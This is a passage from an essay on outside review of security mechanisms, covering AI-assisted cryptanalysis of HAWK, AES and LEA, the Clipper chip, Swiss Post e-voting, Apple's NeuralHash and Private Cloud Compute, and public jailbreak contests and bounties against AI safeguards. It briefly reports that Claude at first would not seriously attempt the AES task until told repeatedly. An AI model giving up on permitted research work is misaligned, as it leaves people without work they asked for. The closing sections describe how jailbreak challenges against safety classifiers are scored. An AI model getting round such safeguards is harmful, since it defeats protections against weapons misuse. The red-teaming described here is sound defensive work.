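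The designers could have restored the margin by doubling the key size. HAWK-1024 would have had to replace HAWK-512, and on the heuristic estimate it would only just have met the target. A public key and a signature would have taken 3,661 bytes together instead of 1,579. According to Qtonic Quantum, someone on the mailing list had already pointed out that this is about the same as the total for the smallest standard version of Dilithium. HAWK would have lost the clear advantage that NIST required of any new lattice scheme. The designers concede on the Hawk website that doubling the parameters, or moving to a more complicated lattice, would make the scheme uncompetitive.

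### Other attacks in the same months

Human cryptographers were also finding problems with HAWK. Dao (2026), in *Weak Keys Break the BUFF Security of HAWK*, refuted the specification's claim that HAWK had several extra security properties, which are meant to hold even if an attacker chooses the public key. The reference program barely checked the keys it received and accepted an all-zero signature with certain degenerate keys. In places, the published proofs had assumed that keys came from honest users, much as the proof for TLS 1.3 had assumed fixed roles. Chi, Lee and Lee (2026), in *HAWK with Hint*, showed how to recover keys from devices that leak information while signing, which is a risk for implementations rather than a flaw in the design.

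A more alarming claim turned out to be wrong. In June, *Cryptanalysis of HAWK* (Nelson, Limbrey and colleagues, 2026) described an attack whose running time would grow only polynomially with the key size, which would have made HAWK insecure at any practical size. The attack depended on four unproven assumptions. Markku-Juhani Saarinen of Tampere University implemented it in two days, using perhaps a few hundred prompts to models from Anthropic and OpenAI. *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (Saarinen, 2026) reports that a crucial step succeeded in 17 of 2,467 trials on a toy version with n = 8, and in none of 51 trials with n = 16. The paper describing the attack implied that doubling n would multiply the number of repetitions by about eight, but the quantity that determines this number rose by a factor of 361. Saarinen traced the problem to the fourth assumption, and Cong Ling, one of the paper's authors,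 later acknowledged that an assumption had failed.

Another AI system found a genuine attack before Anthropic published. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) reports that Hengyi Luo described the attack on NIST's mailing list and credited it to OpenAI's GPT-5.6, working with minimal human guidance. The draft describing it was dated July 17. The attack used different mathematics from Anthropic's and was weaker, reducing the problem for HAWK-512 to a search in 385 dimensions rather than 257. HAWK's designers were still checking it when they withdrew the scheme. But two models from competing companies had found weaknesses in the same scheme within weeks, so Anthropic's result was probably not a fluke.

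### Results on other ciphers

Anthropic announced a second result on the same day, an attack on a shortened AES. AES-128 encrypts in ten rounds, and cryptanalysts attack versions with fewer rounds to see how much security margin is left. Mythos Preview improved a 2013 attack on seven rounds. Nasr and Carlini, the Anthropic researchers responsible for the work, explain that if an attacker runs one input byte through all 256 values and records one output byte after four rounds, only a small fraction of the conceivable output sequences can occur. This weakness lets the attacker store those sequences in a table, guess parts of the key and look for a match. Mythos Preview devised a fingerprint for the sequences that doesn't depend on one of the guessed bytes, which saves a factor of 256. After other optimisations and some added overhead, the attack runs 200 to 800 times faster than before.

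The attacker must still get the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages, which would take over a trillion years at a trillion messages per second. This requirement accounts for most of the attack's total work, so the speed-up hardly changes the total. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate* gives a fairer measure, using a version of the attack that balances messages against computation. That version has a complexity of about 2⁹⁶, compared with 2⁹⁹ in 2013. This is an improvement of roughly 6.5 times, and it does not affect full AES.

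Mythos Preview made a much larger improvement in attacks on LEA, an international standard cipher for small devices. The best published attack on 13 of the cipher's 24 rounds needed 2⁹⁸ pairs of messages. The new one needs fewer than 2³⁰ messages, about a billion, and finishes within an hour on a desktop computer. It does not break all 24 rounds, so users are still protected. Anthropic called the work preliminary because some keys are harder to recover than others and it had not yet published the details.

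In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced results on RSA-1024, an old public-key system that has been retired in favour of longer keys. iXBT's *Устаревшее шифрование раскрыто за секунды*, a Russian news report, says DeepMind's AI agents worked with researchers at the University of California, San Diego and at Inria in France. Before signing a message, RSA software adds fixed padding to prevent forgery. The agents showed that the padding doesn't help if an attacker controls about half or more of the signed block, and they improved the best known forgery attack by a factor of 1,600. They also cut the work of factoring each additional key by a factor of about 30 when attacking many keys at once. Nothing in the article supports the headline's claim that the encryption was broken "in seconds". Keys of 2,048 bits or more are not at risk.

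These are selected successes. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) gives a broader picture. It tests five models on 191 schemes, most of them from NIST competitions. A model passes a test only if its program defeats the scheme again with fresh secrets. The models broke between 32 and 42 of the 49 schemes with known practical attacks and, at full strength, between 6 and 12 of the 142 schemes without one.

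Models may have read about the older attacks in training, so Fluri and colleagues examined how the models reached their answers and often found that their approach differed from the published one. Some of the flaws appear to be new. Two Claude models separately recovered the full 128-bit key of SpoC, an encryption scheme, after only two queries. Another attack exposed an error in the security proof of KINDI, a post-quantum scheme. Some successes against weakened schemes are less impressive because an AI system designed many of them and sometimes introduced mistakes that made them easy to break. Three of the paper's eight authors work at Anthropic, which makes three of the five models.

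The benchmark includes schemes that NIST dropped early. Bernstein could not tell whether the designs NIST kept had failed more often because they were worse or because more people had attacked them. Researchers could now have the same model attack every design with the same budget and compare the results.

### Cheap attempts and expensive checks

Repeating the HAWK effort on all 40 first-round signature schemes would cost $4 million, at $100,000 each. That is little for a standard that would protect much of the internet, but the estimate is based on two successes, so it doesn't show what a search costs when there is less to find. Some attempts cost far less. *Do Alice and Bob Dream of the Oracle?* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports thirteen results on shortened or weakened versions of AES and of Keccak, the design behind SHA-3. The model fees were less than $1,000, not counting the computers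 that ran the attacks. One result solved a public challenge, open for fifteen years, on six rounds of a small Keccak variant.

Checking an attack can take longer than finding it. Mythos Preview took about a week to find the AES attack, and two researchers then spent nearly a month convincing themselves that it was correct. *An improved attack on 7-round AES* (2026) reports that they spent several hundred hours on the work, including writing the paper. Neither was an expert in cryptography, so specialists might have been quicker. But nobody can run an attack that needs 2⁸⁹ operations, so someone has to follow the argument. The HAWK and LEA attacks were much easier to check because they recover actual keys.

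Matthew Green, who had criticised TETRA's secret ciphers, writes on his blog, Cryptography Engineering (2026), that his main concern is verification. In his experience, models are better at producing results that look real than at producing real ones. Formal, computer-checkable proofs would help, but a human expert still has to check that the theorem is the intended one. On NIST's mailing list, Saarinen proposed that AI-assisted attacks always come with such a proof or a working demonstration on a smaller target. Another cryptographer, Daniel Apon, wanted agreed rules for judging AI-generated claims before such claims overwhelm human reviewers.

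AI systems can also reduce the burden, as when Saarinen tested the polynomial attack in two days. If the test program had taken him months to write, HAWK might have stayed under suspicion for the wrong reason.

The same division applies to AI safeguards. A reviewer who claims to have found a jailbreak can demonstrate it, and the developer can run it again. There is no equally easy way to test a claim that a classifier is sound, whether a person or a model makes it.

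### Shared blind spots and unequal access

Many runs of one model may find far fewer flaws than the same number of independent reviewers. Suppose a run has a 30% chance of finding any given flaw. If the runs are independent, ten of them miss it only 0.7¹⁰ = 2.8% of the time. But if the model always finds the same 30% of flaws and never finds the rest, ten runs miss 70% of flaws, just as one run does. Real models fall somewhere between these two cases.

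The AES project shows how a shared blind spot can arise. At first, Claude wouldn't seriously try, because it had concluded that nothing easy was left to find in AES, the most-studied cipher. The researchers had to tell it repeatedly to look for new ideas. Liu and colleagues see this as a general failing of models, which give up on a route as soon as the literature describes it as blocked. Models trained on the same papers could all avoid the same routes. This would matter for AI safeguards too, especially if a developer used one of its own models to review a classifier trained on similar data.

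On HAWK, however, two copies of the same model disagreed about the decisive idea, and GPT-5.6 took a different approach. Saarinen has models from different companies check each other's work because their training differs. Researchers could use Fluri and colleagues' benchmark to measure how much this helps by comparing the schemes that every model fails on with those that only some fail on.

Few outsiders could have repeated Anthropic's search. Mythos Preview was not publicly available, and Green remarked that he had neither the model nor $100,000 to spend. Saarinen complains that commercial models often hinder cryptographic research, and compares this to the US government's attempts to control cryptography in the 1990s. He nevertheless used AI to develop an attack that solved several old challenge problems for McEliece, a different family of encryption, some within minutes on a laptop. Those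 problems used unusually weak settings, so the attack doesn't threaten the standard version, but it does show that an academic can contribute without the most powerful model.

Liu and colleagues propose an "Open Oracle", a public set of analytical tools built on models whose weights anyone can download. They extend Kerckhoffs's principle from the cipher to the tools that test it. Outsiders could then rerun an analysis with the same model, and no company could refuse them access. Open models were weaker but still useful in Fluri and colleagues' tests, where GLM-5.2 broke 32 of the 49 known-weak schemes and Mythos 5, the best performer, broke 42.

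Attackers could use the same tools. This poses little risk for a candidate nobody has deployed, but more for old ciphers in radios and industrial equipment, which owners may be unable to replace. Restricting the tools doesn't remove the danger, because whoever has the strongest model may learn of those flaws first and need not tell anyone. Anthropic shared its results in advance with the US government and industry partners, and it says researchers still have to work out what to do when a model breaks something people rely on.

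### Two readings of HAWK

On one reading, which Anthropic shares, the process worked. NIST published the design so that people would attack it, and somebody did before anyone relied on it. As with SIKE, users had nothing to replace. NIST had also asked for more work on the problem that turned out to be weak. Green thinks AI systems have become good at cryptanalysis at an ideal time, while the world is still choosing its post-quantum algorithms. He expects public-key schemes to be more vulnerable than ciphers like AES, because they need a convenient mathematical structure and few people have studied the newer schemes.

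The other reading is that two rounds of expert review were not enough. HAWK survived as many rounds as the entire AES competition had. The attack only extends well-known tools, which Green finds particularly concerning, and one of HAWK's designers had published a key part of the argument a year earlier. If Mythos Preview had arrived a few years later, the same attack might have hit a finished standard. Ling, whose own group had been working on HAWK, told the mailing list that AI had beaten humans at cryptanalysis. One scheme is too little evidence for that claim. Bruce Schneier was more cautious in Schneier on Security's *Measuring LLMs’ Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* (2026), calling the results early but worth watching.

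The two readings are compatible. Waiting to deploy HAWK protected everyone, but nearly three years without a serious attack was weak evidence of its strength, because too little effort had gone into finding one. AI systems now make that effort easier to supply, so a competition could require a minimum amount of it in every round instead of relying on volunteers.

NIST would also need to know about failed attacks. Eight signature candidates remain, and Anthropic says it has begun auditing other schemes. If companies announce only their successes, NIST won't know whether a candidate with no reported attack has withstood a thousand hours of attempts by a strong model or has never been tested. A public record of unsuccessful attempts, listing the model, the budget and the approaches tried, would let NIST distinguish the two cases.

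## Mechanisms opened to outside inspection before or at launch

NIST can drop a broken candidate algorithm with little disruption because nobody uses it yet. A company or government with a finished product has more to lose, and it usually decides which parts outsiders may see. In the Clipper chip, Swiss Post's voting system and Apple's image scanner, reviewers found no serious problems in the part they examined, but other people soon broke a neighbouring part. Outsiders can inspect the software of Apple's Private Cloud Compute, but they have to trust its hardware.

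### The Clipper chip

In 1992 AT&T announced a device that encrypted telephone calls with DES. The US government feared that criminals would use it to escape wiretaps, so the National Security Agency (NSA) hurriedly designed an alternative. Matt Blaze, who was then starting his career at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011) that AT&T agreed to switch in return for a government promise to buy many of the new devices.

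The new device contained the Clipper chip, which the government announced in April 1993. The chip encrypted conversations with Skipjack, a secret NSA cipher with an 80-bit key, but also gave police a way to decrypt them. Before any encrypted traffic, it sent a 128-bit block called the Law Enforcement Access Field (LEAF), which held a copy of the conversation's key, encrypted under another key unique to that chip. Two agencies each held one component of the chip's unique key and would hand it over for an authorised wiretap.

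#### What the panel examined

NIST invited eleven experts to study Skipjack, on condition that they got a security clearance and kept the design secret. Six declined. The other five published their findings on July 28, 1993, about six months before the government made the system a federal standard.

*SKIPJACK Review Interim Report* (Brickell, Denning and colleagues, 1993) describes a five-member panel's unusually deep access to the Skipjack encryption algorithm. Skipjack's designer explained the reason for every feature, and the head of the NSA's evaluation team went through that team's results with the panel. Its members also ran their own tests on an NSA supercomputer, with NSA staff helping to write the programs. The panel was not entirely disinterested, because one member, David Maher, was working on AT&T's use of the Skipjack chip at the time.

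The panel's estimate for trying every key is easy to check. Skipjack's key is 24 bits longer than that of DES, so it has about 17 million (2²⁴) times as many possible keys. If the cost of computing halves every eighteen months, the cost of breaking Skipjack would take 24 × 1.5 = 36 years to fall to the 1993 cost of breaking DES.

The panel had less evidence about shortcuts for breaking the cipher. It acknowledged that a full evaluation would take many person-years, and it had about five weeks, so it concentrated on the NSA's evaluation, in which dozens of people had tried to break the cipher, many for at least a year. The panel also checked that the output looked random, tried two suspicious keys, and tested differential cryptanalysis, which compares how pairs of similar messages encrypt. It concluded that there was "no significant risk" of a shortcut, though much of its confidence depended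 on trusting the NSA.

Brickell and colleagues did not give a verdict on the LEAF, although NSA staff had briefed them on it and they knew that users' security depended on the whole system. The government was still designing the key escrow arrangements, so they left everything except the cipher for a later report.

The reviewers also explained why Skipjack had to stay secret. The cipher met Kerckhoffs's principle because its strength didn't depend on secrecy, but the wiretap feature relied on the algorithm being secret. Anyone who knew the algorithm could build a device that communicated with Clipper chips without sending a working Law Enforcement Access Field (LEAF).

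#### Blaze's finding

People could do this without knowing the algorithm. After Blaze and a colleague posted a factual summary of an NSA briefing online, the NSA invited him to its headquarters and gave him sample cards containing a later version of the chip. He asked to publish what he found, and the NSA agreed.

The format of the LEAF was classified, so Blaze fed the card altered versions and noted which ones it accepted. A receiving chip wouldn't decrypt anything until it had a valid LEAF. But it didn't have the sending chip's unique key, so it couldn't check whether the conversation key inside the LEAF was genuine. It could test only a checksum, a short value computed from the other data. The LEAF used 32 of its 128 bits for the chip's serial number and 80 for the encrypted key, which left 16 for the checksum.

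A random block therefore had a 1 in 2¹⁶ chance of passing. A user could test random blocks on their own chip until one passed, which would take about 65,536 attempts on average, and then send that block with the call. The other person's chip would accept it too, and a wiretapper who opened it would find nonsense. Blaze's draft estimated that the search would take 28 minutes. With a 32-bit checksum, it would have taken about three and a half years, but the LEAF had no room for one.

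Blaze sent his draft to the NSA in the spring of 1994, and the *New York Times* soon put the story on its front page. NIST's *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper*, issued on June 2, makes several fair points. Nobody could use the technique to read other people's calls, 28 minutes is too long to wait for a telephone connection, and a criminal could more easily add a second layer of encryption. The delay would matter much less for email, though, which was one of the NSA's intended uses for the cards. NIST also said that government researchers had known the feature could be defeated and had accepted this. If so, outsiders could not examine the government's decision about the system's main selling point to law enforcement until Blaze found the problem himself.

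NIST kept the system. Blaze thinks his paper may have hastened the system's end, but that it would have failed anyway because it required expensive chips when software encryption was becoming almost free, and because its store of keys would have attracted thieves. AT&T was the only company that built a full product around the system.

#### After declassification

The Skipjack encryption algorithm became public in June 1998. The Department of Defense's *Encryption Formulas Declassified* (1998) says the release would let companies make compatible software and smartcards. Schneier (1998), in *The 1998 Crypto Year-in-Review*, writes that the NSA wanted a software version of its Fortezza security card and could get it only by declassifying the card's algorithms.

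A day after NIST posted the SkipJack design, Biham, Biryukov and colleagues reported an attack on 16 of the cipher's 32 rounds after several hours of work (*Initial Observations on the SkipJack Encryption Algorithm*, 1998). They suggested that the cipher might not have a large margin of safety.

Three of the same researchers, Biham, Biryukov and Shamir (2005), then attacked 31 rounds in *Cryptanalysis of Skipjack Reduced to 31 Rounds Using Impossible Differentials*. Their attack uses the fact that certain differences between two messages can never turn into certain other differences 24 rounds later. If a guessed key implies that this has happened, the attacker can discard it as wrong. Codebreakers in the Second World War used a similar trick against the Enigma machine, which never encrypted a letter as itself. The attack takes about 2⁷⁸ steps instead of 2⁸⁰, so it is only four times faster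 than trying every key, and it doesn't extend to the full cipher. But the safety margin was thin. The attack fell only one round short, and when the researchers removed just three of the cipher's 320 exclusive-or operations, they could break all 32 rounds on a personal computer in seconds.

The five experts were therefore right that nobody would find a practical shortcut soon. They did not report how small the design's safety margin was, and they could hardly have known that with five weeks and the methods of 1993.

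### Swiss Post's e-voting system

A Swiss federal ordinance required the source code of certain voting systems to be available free on the internet, and entitled anyone to study it and publish the results. On February 7, 2019, Swiss Post released the code of a new system, built by the Spanish company Scytl and intended for up to 100% of voters in the cantons that adopted it. Between February 25 and March 24, Swiss Post also let people attack a running copy. No canton had used the new version in a real vote, but four had used an earlier one since 2016.

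Swiss Post required researchers who got the code officially to agree not to publish a vulnerability until 45 days after their last exchange with the code's owners about it. The code soon leaked, and the team that published the most serious flaw had downloaded an unofficial copy without signing anything.

#### A proof that could lie

The new system was supposed to let auditors detect fraud even by the people running it. Before the votes are decrypted, several servers in turn shuffle and re-encrypt them, so that nobody can link a vote to a voter. Each server must prove that the votes it puts out are the votes it received, without revealing how it shuffled them. The proof relies on commitments, which work like sealed envelopes. The server fixes a value in advance and can reveal it later, but it shouldn't be able to change it.

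Lewis, Pereira and Teague (2019), in *Ceci n'est pas une preuve*, showed that a dishonest server could change a value after committing to it. In simplified form, a commitment to a value *a* is C = Hʳ × Gᵃ, where H and G are public constants and *r* is a random number that hides *a*. If the server knows a number *e* with G = Hᵉ, it can pretend it committed to another value *b* by announcing r + e(a − b) in place of *r*. Suppose H = 2 and G = 8, so *e* is 3. A server that commits to 5 with r = 4 publishes 2⁴ × 8⁵ = 2¹⁹. It can later claim it committed to 2 with r = 13, because 2¹³ × 8² is also 2¹⁹.

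The real system does this arithmetic modulo a 2,048-bit prime, which makes it infeasible to work out *e* from H and G. But Scytl's program created each constant by raising a fixed number to a random exponent, and a server that kept those exponents could use them to forge proofs. Lewis and colleagues supplied a false proof that passed the official check although the votes had changed. Dual_EC_DRBG had the same kind of weakness, since whoever chose its two points could have known how they were related. The usual remedy is to derive the constants publicly from a hash function, so that anyone can check that nobody chose them to have a secret relation.

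In one version of the attack, the first server needs the random numbers that voters' computers used, which an attacker could get by, for example, infecting those computers. In the other, the last server doesn't need those numbers, but it can change votes freely only if the election uses certain settings. The researchers saw no evidence that anyone had planted the flaw.

They published on March 12, 33 days after the code came out. Thomas Haines in Norway and Rolf Haenni in Bern had independently found the same problem, which suggests that specialists could spot it fairly easily once they had access to the code.

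#### Swiss Post's response

Swiss Post's *Error in the source code discovered and rectified* stresses that an attacker would have needed control of its secured computers and help from several insiders. This is a weak defence because the proof was meant to catch insiders. The Federal Chancellery's *Release of source code leads to discovery of flaw* (2019) says that the system did not meet the legal requirements and asks Swiss Post to reconsider its conditions for access to the code.

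Researchers soon found another flaw in the part that lets voters check their own votes. Each voter receives a paper sheet with a secret code for every option, and the website must show the code for the option chosen. Haines, Lewis and colleagues explain in *How not to prove your election outcome* that an infected computer could submit a meaningless vote and still get the right code back. The computer had to prove that its vote and codes matched, but the program left part of the statement being proved out of a hash, so the computer could make up the statement after making the proof. The Federal Chancellery (2019) confirmed that the flaw affected the part of the system already in use. Swiss Post ruled out past manipulation because meaningless votes would have shown up when officials decrypted the ballot box. It withdrew the system from the vote of May 19, and no canton used it in that October's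 federal elections either.

The live attack did not breach the ballot box, but the published source code contained errors, according to Swiss Post's *Ballot box not hacked, errors in the source code* (2019).

| | Attack on a running copy | Reading the source code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Findings submitted by the end of the test | 173 | 84 |
| Findings that Swiss Post accepted | 16 | 28 |
| Critical findings | 0 | 3 |

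About 3,200 people from 137 countries signed up to attack Swiss Post's e-voting system, and none of them got into the ballot box. If Swiss Post had run only that test, it could have announced a complete success. The test missed the system's flaws because intruders look for a way into a server, and the flaws lay in what the server could do if its operator was dishonest. SocietyByte's *Vulnerabilities discovered in Swiss Post's e-voting system*, by researchers in Bern, adds that the serious flaws were already visible in the written specification.

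#### What the certificate had missed

Swiss Post had described the code as certified when it released it. SocietyByte blames the certification rules, which dated from 2013. Researchers did not show until the end of 2018 that a specification must define every step of an audit, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the checks are complete. The certifiers were still using the old rules, so the system passed even though nobody could fully verify its results.

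Swiss Post admitted that somebody had identified the error in the shuffle proof in 2017 and that Scytl had not fully corrected it, so the certified code contained a known fault. Scytl's formal proof of security assumed that the shuffle was sound. As with WPA2, the proof may have been correct about everything it covered.

The Chancellery continued outside review. It commissioned three independent reports on the older system and hired several of the people who had found the flaws, including Vanessa Teague, Olivier Pereira and Haenni. Public and appointed review both continued while Swiss Post developed a replacement. In October 2021, work by Teague, Pereira and Haines for the government led Swiss Post's staff to an error, which Swiss Post rated as high severity in *New findings from the public verification*. Before the new system was in use, Cortier, Debant and Gaudry (2022) showed in *A privacy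 attack on the Swiss Post e-voting system* that dishonest authorities could learn how chosen voters had voted. Another team later used a computer to check the mathematics of the shuffle proof and tested output from the new system with the resulting program.

Swiss cantons began using the replacement in June 2023, four years after the withdrawal, and the reviews continue. When Swiss Post changed how its administrators log in to certain servers, the Chancellery ordered a new examination, and an inspection in September and October 2025 found two shortcomings in physical access to the machines. Without further reviews, a certificate would have described a slightly outdated version of the system.

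### Apple's scanner for child abuse images

The first two cases concerned conventional cryptography, but in August 2021 Apple announced a mechanism that depended on a neural network. The company planned an update later that year that would check photographs on American customers' iPhones against a list of known child abuse images before the photographs were uploaded to its iCloud storage service.

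A hash function gives each file a fingerprint. There are more possible files than fingerprints, so some different files must share one, which is called a collision. With a good cryptographic hash, nobody can find a collision in practice, but changing a single pixel gives a completely different fingerprint, so the hash is useless for recognising resized photographs. Apple therefore trained a network, NeuralHash, to give similar pictures the same 96-bit fingerprint. Matching similar pictures also makes collisions much easier to produce, because someone who has the network can alter a picture little by little and check whether its fingerprint is getting closer to a target.

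Apple published a technical description and assessments by several outside academics, most of whom wrote about the cryptography. The system would let Apple learn about matches only after an account had about thirty of them, and employees would then look at the pictures. Apple did not publish the neural network that computed the fingerprints, but an earlier version was already on customers' devices. On August 18, less than two weeks after the announcement, a developer calling himself Asuhariet Ygvar posted instructions for extracting it. Within hours, Cory Cornelius, a researcher at Intel, had made a grey smudge with the same fingerprint as a photograph of a dog. Brad Dwyer of the software company Roboflow then searched a collection of over a million photographs and found two pairs of unrelated, unaltered ones with matching fingerprints. Even one such pair would have been extremely unlikely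 if all 2⁹⁶ fingerprints were equally likely.

Apple replied that this was a generic version and not the one it would use, that the threshold and the human check allowed for collisions, and that its servers would run a second, secret hash on any matches. The threshold protects strongly against accidents. If each photograph had an independent one in a million chance of a false match, someone with 100,000 photographs would expect 0.1 false matches, and the chance of thirty would be negligible. The threshold does much less against an attacker who deliberately makes thirty colliding pictures and sends them to a victim, which is the case the second hash was meant for. Keeping that hash secret was reasonable by Swire's argument, because an attacker would get no reply to learn from, but it also prevented outsiders from testing the part that now mattered most.

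Researchers in Darmstadt later showed the opposite problem, that small edits could change a picture's fingerprint and so hide it from the scanner. Apple had already paused the plan on September 3, 2021, citing feedback from customers, campaigners and researchers, and it abandoned the plan in December 2022. The collisions probably weren't decisive, because most critics objected that governments could make Apple search for other kinds of picture, which even a perfect hash would not have prevented.

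Still, Apple never deployed the mechanism, and people who had the network found collisions in less than a day. Apple could have gotten the same result before its announcement by giving the network to a few people who wanted to break it.

### Private Cloud Compute

Apple took a more open approach with Private Cloud Compute (PCC), the servers that handle AI requests too demanding for a phone. It promised that the servers would use a request only to answer it, keep nothing afterwards, and prevent even Apple's staff from seeing the request. Customers can't observe what the servers do, so Apple had to give them some reason to believe these promises.

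Apple described the design of Private Cloud Compute in June 2024 and gave auditors and selected researchers early access. On October 24 it opened the system to public inspection, publishing a security guide, the software images that the servers run, tools for running them on a Mac, and source code for a few important components. It also offered up to $1 million for reports of the most serious flaws. The general release followed on October 28, four days after the public could first inspect the software and more than four months after Apple described the design.

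Inspecting an image is worth little if the servers run something else. Apple links the two as follows:

1. Apple computes a cryptographic hash of each software release and adds it to a transparency log.
2. Researchers download the release, compute the hash themselves and look for it in the log. They then know that they are studying a version Apple has declared.
3. When a server starts, code built into its chip checks and measures the software that it loads. A separate security processor, the Secure Enclave, signs a statement containing the measurements and the server's public encryption key.
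4. The customer's phone checks that the signature belongs to a server that Apple has certified, and that the measurements match a release in the log.
5. Only then does the phone encrypt the request, in such a way that only servers that passed the check can read it. If Apple started a server with undeclared software, phones would refuse to send it anything.

The log has to be hard to rewrite. A common method is to arrange the hashes in a tree, where each branch holds a hash of the two below it, so the root depends on every entry. To prove that a release is in a log of a million entries, the operator needs to supply only about twenty hashes, since 2²⁰ is roughly a million. Anyone who has kept an old root can also ask for proof that the new log only adds to the old one. An operator could still show one person a different log from everyone else's, so outsiders need to compare the roots they receive.

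These steps establish which software is running, but not whether it is any good. Most of what Apple publishes is compiled code, which is slow to read. Apple also allows itself up to 90 days to publish a release after logging it, so a server can handle requests with software that nobody outside Apple has yet examined. During that time, the log deters misconduct more than it prevents it, because a dishonest release would leave evidence. No break of PCC's central promises is widely known, but as with OCB2, this is weak evidence that they hold without a record of how hard people have tried to break them.

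#### What the hardware has to guarantee

The whole chain depends on the signature in step 3, which is trustworthy only if nobody can extract the signing key from the Secure Enclave and the built-in start-up code measures the software correctly. That code is permanent, so Apple couldn't fix a serious mistake in it with an update. Apple also makes the chips and issues the certificates. If it certified a key that it kept on an ordinary computer, it could make that computer appear to be running any release in the log, and a phone couldn't detect the deception.

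Apple photographs its servers' components and checks them before use, with an observer from outside the company. It sends requests through another company's relay, which hides the customer's internet address, so someone who had taken over one server couldn't easily steer a particular person's requests to it. These precautions are sensible, but outsiders have to take most of them on trust.

In 2025 academics demonstrated this risk in similar technology. Using equipment costing under $1,000, they spied on the connection between a server's processor and its memory, and recovered keys that Intel processors use to certify the software they run. Apple's chips are built differently, and the attack doesn't carry over directly. But it required physical access, which the operator of a data centre always has.

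### Replaying an AI developer's safety tests

The log for Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC) addresses privacy. In 2026, Audrey Tang, formerly Taiwan's digital minister, proposed that AI developers use similar tools to let the public check their safety tests. Developers report test results in a document called a system card, and may also publish a safety case and invite auditors, but outsiders currently can't confirm that the tested model is the one on sale or that the published transcripts are complete. The model sold under a given name may even change from one day to the next.

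Under Tang's proposal, the name of each deployed model version would include a hash, so that people could tell when the model changed. The developer would run the system card tests inside a sealed region of a processor, which would record every input and the complete transcripts and certify which model produced them. The developer would also deposit an exact copy of the model with a third party, under a release timetable fixed in advance. The copy might become public once freely available models were at least as capable in every risk area the developer tracks. Anyone could then check the hash, rerun the tests and compare the transcripts.

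Tests are hard to rerun exactly because computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order of operations can change the result. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, 10¹⁶ + 1 − 10¹⁶ gives 0 from left to right, while 10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶ + 1 gives 1. AI servers often change the order depending on how many other requests they are handling, and a tiny difference can lead the model to choose another word. Tang therefore calls for deterministic inference, in which the same input always gives the same output, though this would probably make the model slower.

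A hash of the model alone would also leave out the classifiers around it, which a developer could loosen after the test without changing the hash. The hash should therefore cover every component that affects what users can get. The sealed region depends on the same kind of hardware guarantees as PCC. Tang suggests that developers could use zero-knowledge proofs before the model's release to show mathematically that a particular model produced a particular output, without revealing its weights. This would reduce the dependence on hardware, but such proofs still take far more computation than running the model.

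The delay is the largest compromise, because most of a model's users will have moved on by the time it is safe to publish, and discovering a false report then would be too late to protect them. A developer that knows people will eventually check its report still has more reason to be honest. But it has no more reason to choose difficult tests, because anyone who reran an easy one would get the same reassuring result.

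## Public challenges, bounties and re-tests of AI safeguards

Finding what a developer's tests miss requires attackers who choose their own methods. Developers have tried to attract them with challenges and cash bounties, and academics have re-tested each other's published defences on their own initiative.

### How a challenge works

The organiser gives contestants access to a protected model and a list of questions that the safeguard should block. Contestants normally see only the model's replies. The top prize usually goes to whoever finds a universal jailbreak, which in these contests means one technique that gets a detailed answer to every question on the list. A person or another model judges the answers. The rules state whether contestants may publish their findings.

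Organisers can also define a break by how often it works. OpenAI runs a general bounty for AI safety problems. It accepts attacks that hijack a user's AI agent, but only if they work at least half the time.

The best-known early event was at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas, in August 2023. About 2,200 people attacked eight language models from different companies. Each person had 50 minutes to try some of 21 tasks, such as getting a model to state something false or reveal a hidden number. They produced more than 17,000 conversations, and the organisers published an analysis the following year. The event showed that AI companies would let strangers attack their models in public, but it did not test any particular safeguard well, because few people can do serious work in 50 minutes.

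### Anthropic's two trials

In early 2025 Anthropic roughly followed the practice of cryptographers by publishing a safeguard's design and letting anyone attack it before using it in its products. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the safeguard, a set of filters for a model's inputs and outputs. Anthropic wrote a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, had a model generate examples of each, and trained the filters on those examples.

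In the first trial, which was by invitation, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months trying to get a prototype to answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harms. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, and nobody found one. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and needed too much computing power to be practical.

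Anthropic then built a more practical version and tested it on 10,000 machine-written attacks. The attacks succeeded 86% of the time against the model without the filters and 4.4% of the time with them. Running the filters took about 24% more computing power.

From February 3 to 10, anyone could attack an updated system, this time by trying to get it to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got it to answer all eight in the first five days, but four entrants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their techniques universal and another borderline, and paid the four a total of $55,000.

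A model graded each answer by comparing it with one from a system without safeguards. It sometimes refused to grade an answer, and Anthropic estimates that 0.26% of the results would have been different with a better grader. The contest was easier than a real attack in two ways. Contestants learned at once whether an answer was good enough, which a real attacker could find out only by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, whereas in normal use it could watch for repeated attempts and patch the weakness.

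Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, was disappointed that Anthropic counted only universal jailbreaks, because a technique that gets answers to only some of the questions also reveals a gap. For example, a technique that works on each of ten questions 70% of the time, independently, would work on seven on average but on all ten only 2.8% of the time (0.7¹⁰), so it would probably win nothing. Partial success was also common in the open trial, where all 339 participants Anthropic counted got past the first question. One reason for the strict rule is that someone trying to make a weapon may need help with every step.

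Anthropic later developed the probe-based design mentioned earlier, a successor that needs less compute. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that, in more than 1,700 hours of attempts, no attack got the protected model to answer all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would.

### OpenAI's biology bounties

OpenAI has run similar contests with larger prizes but much less openness. *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 for a single prompt that would make ChatGPT agent answer ten questions about biological and chemical dangers. *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) set the same task for GPT-5 but also required that the attack not trigger moderation. OpenAI had already deployed both models when it invited applications.

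OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) cut the number of questions to five and covered only Codex Desktop, one of the products that run the model. heise's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program for biosafety* gives the testing period as April 28 to July 27. In July, OpenAI (2026) turned the bounty into a permanent private programme, added GPT-5.6 and doubled the top prize.

| Trial | Before or after launch | Who took part | Questions | Top prize | Published result |
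| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
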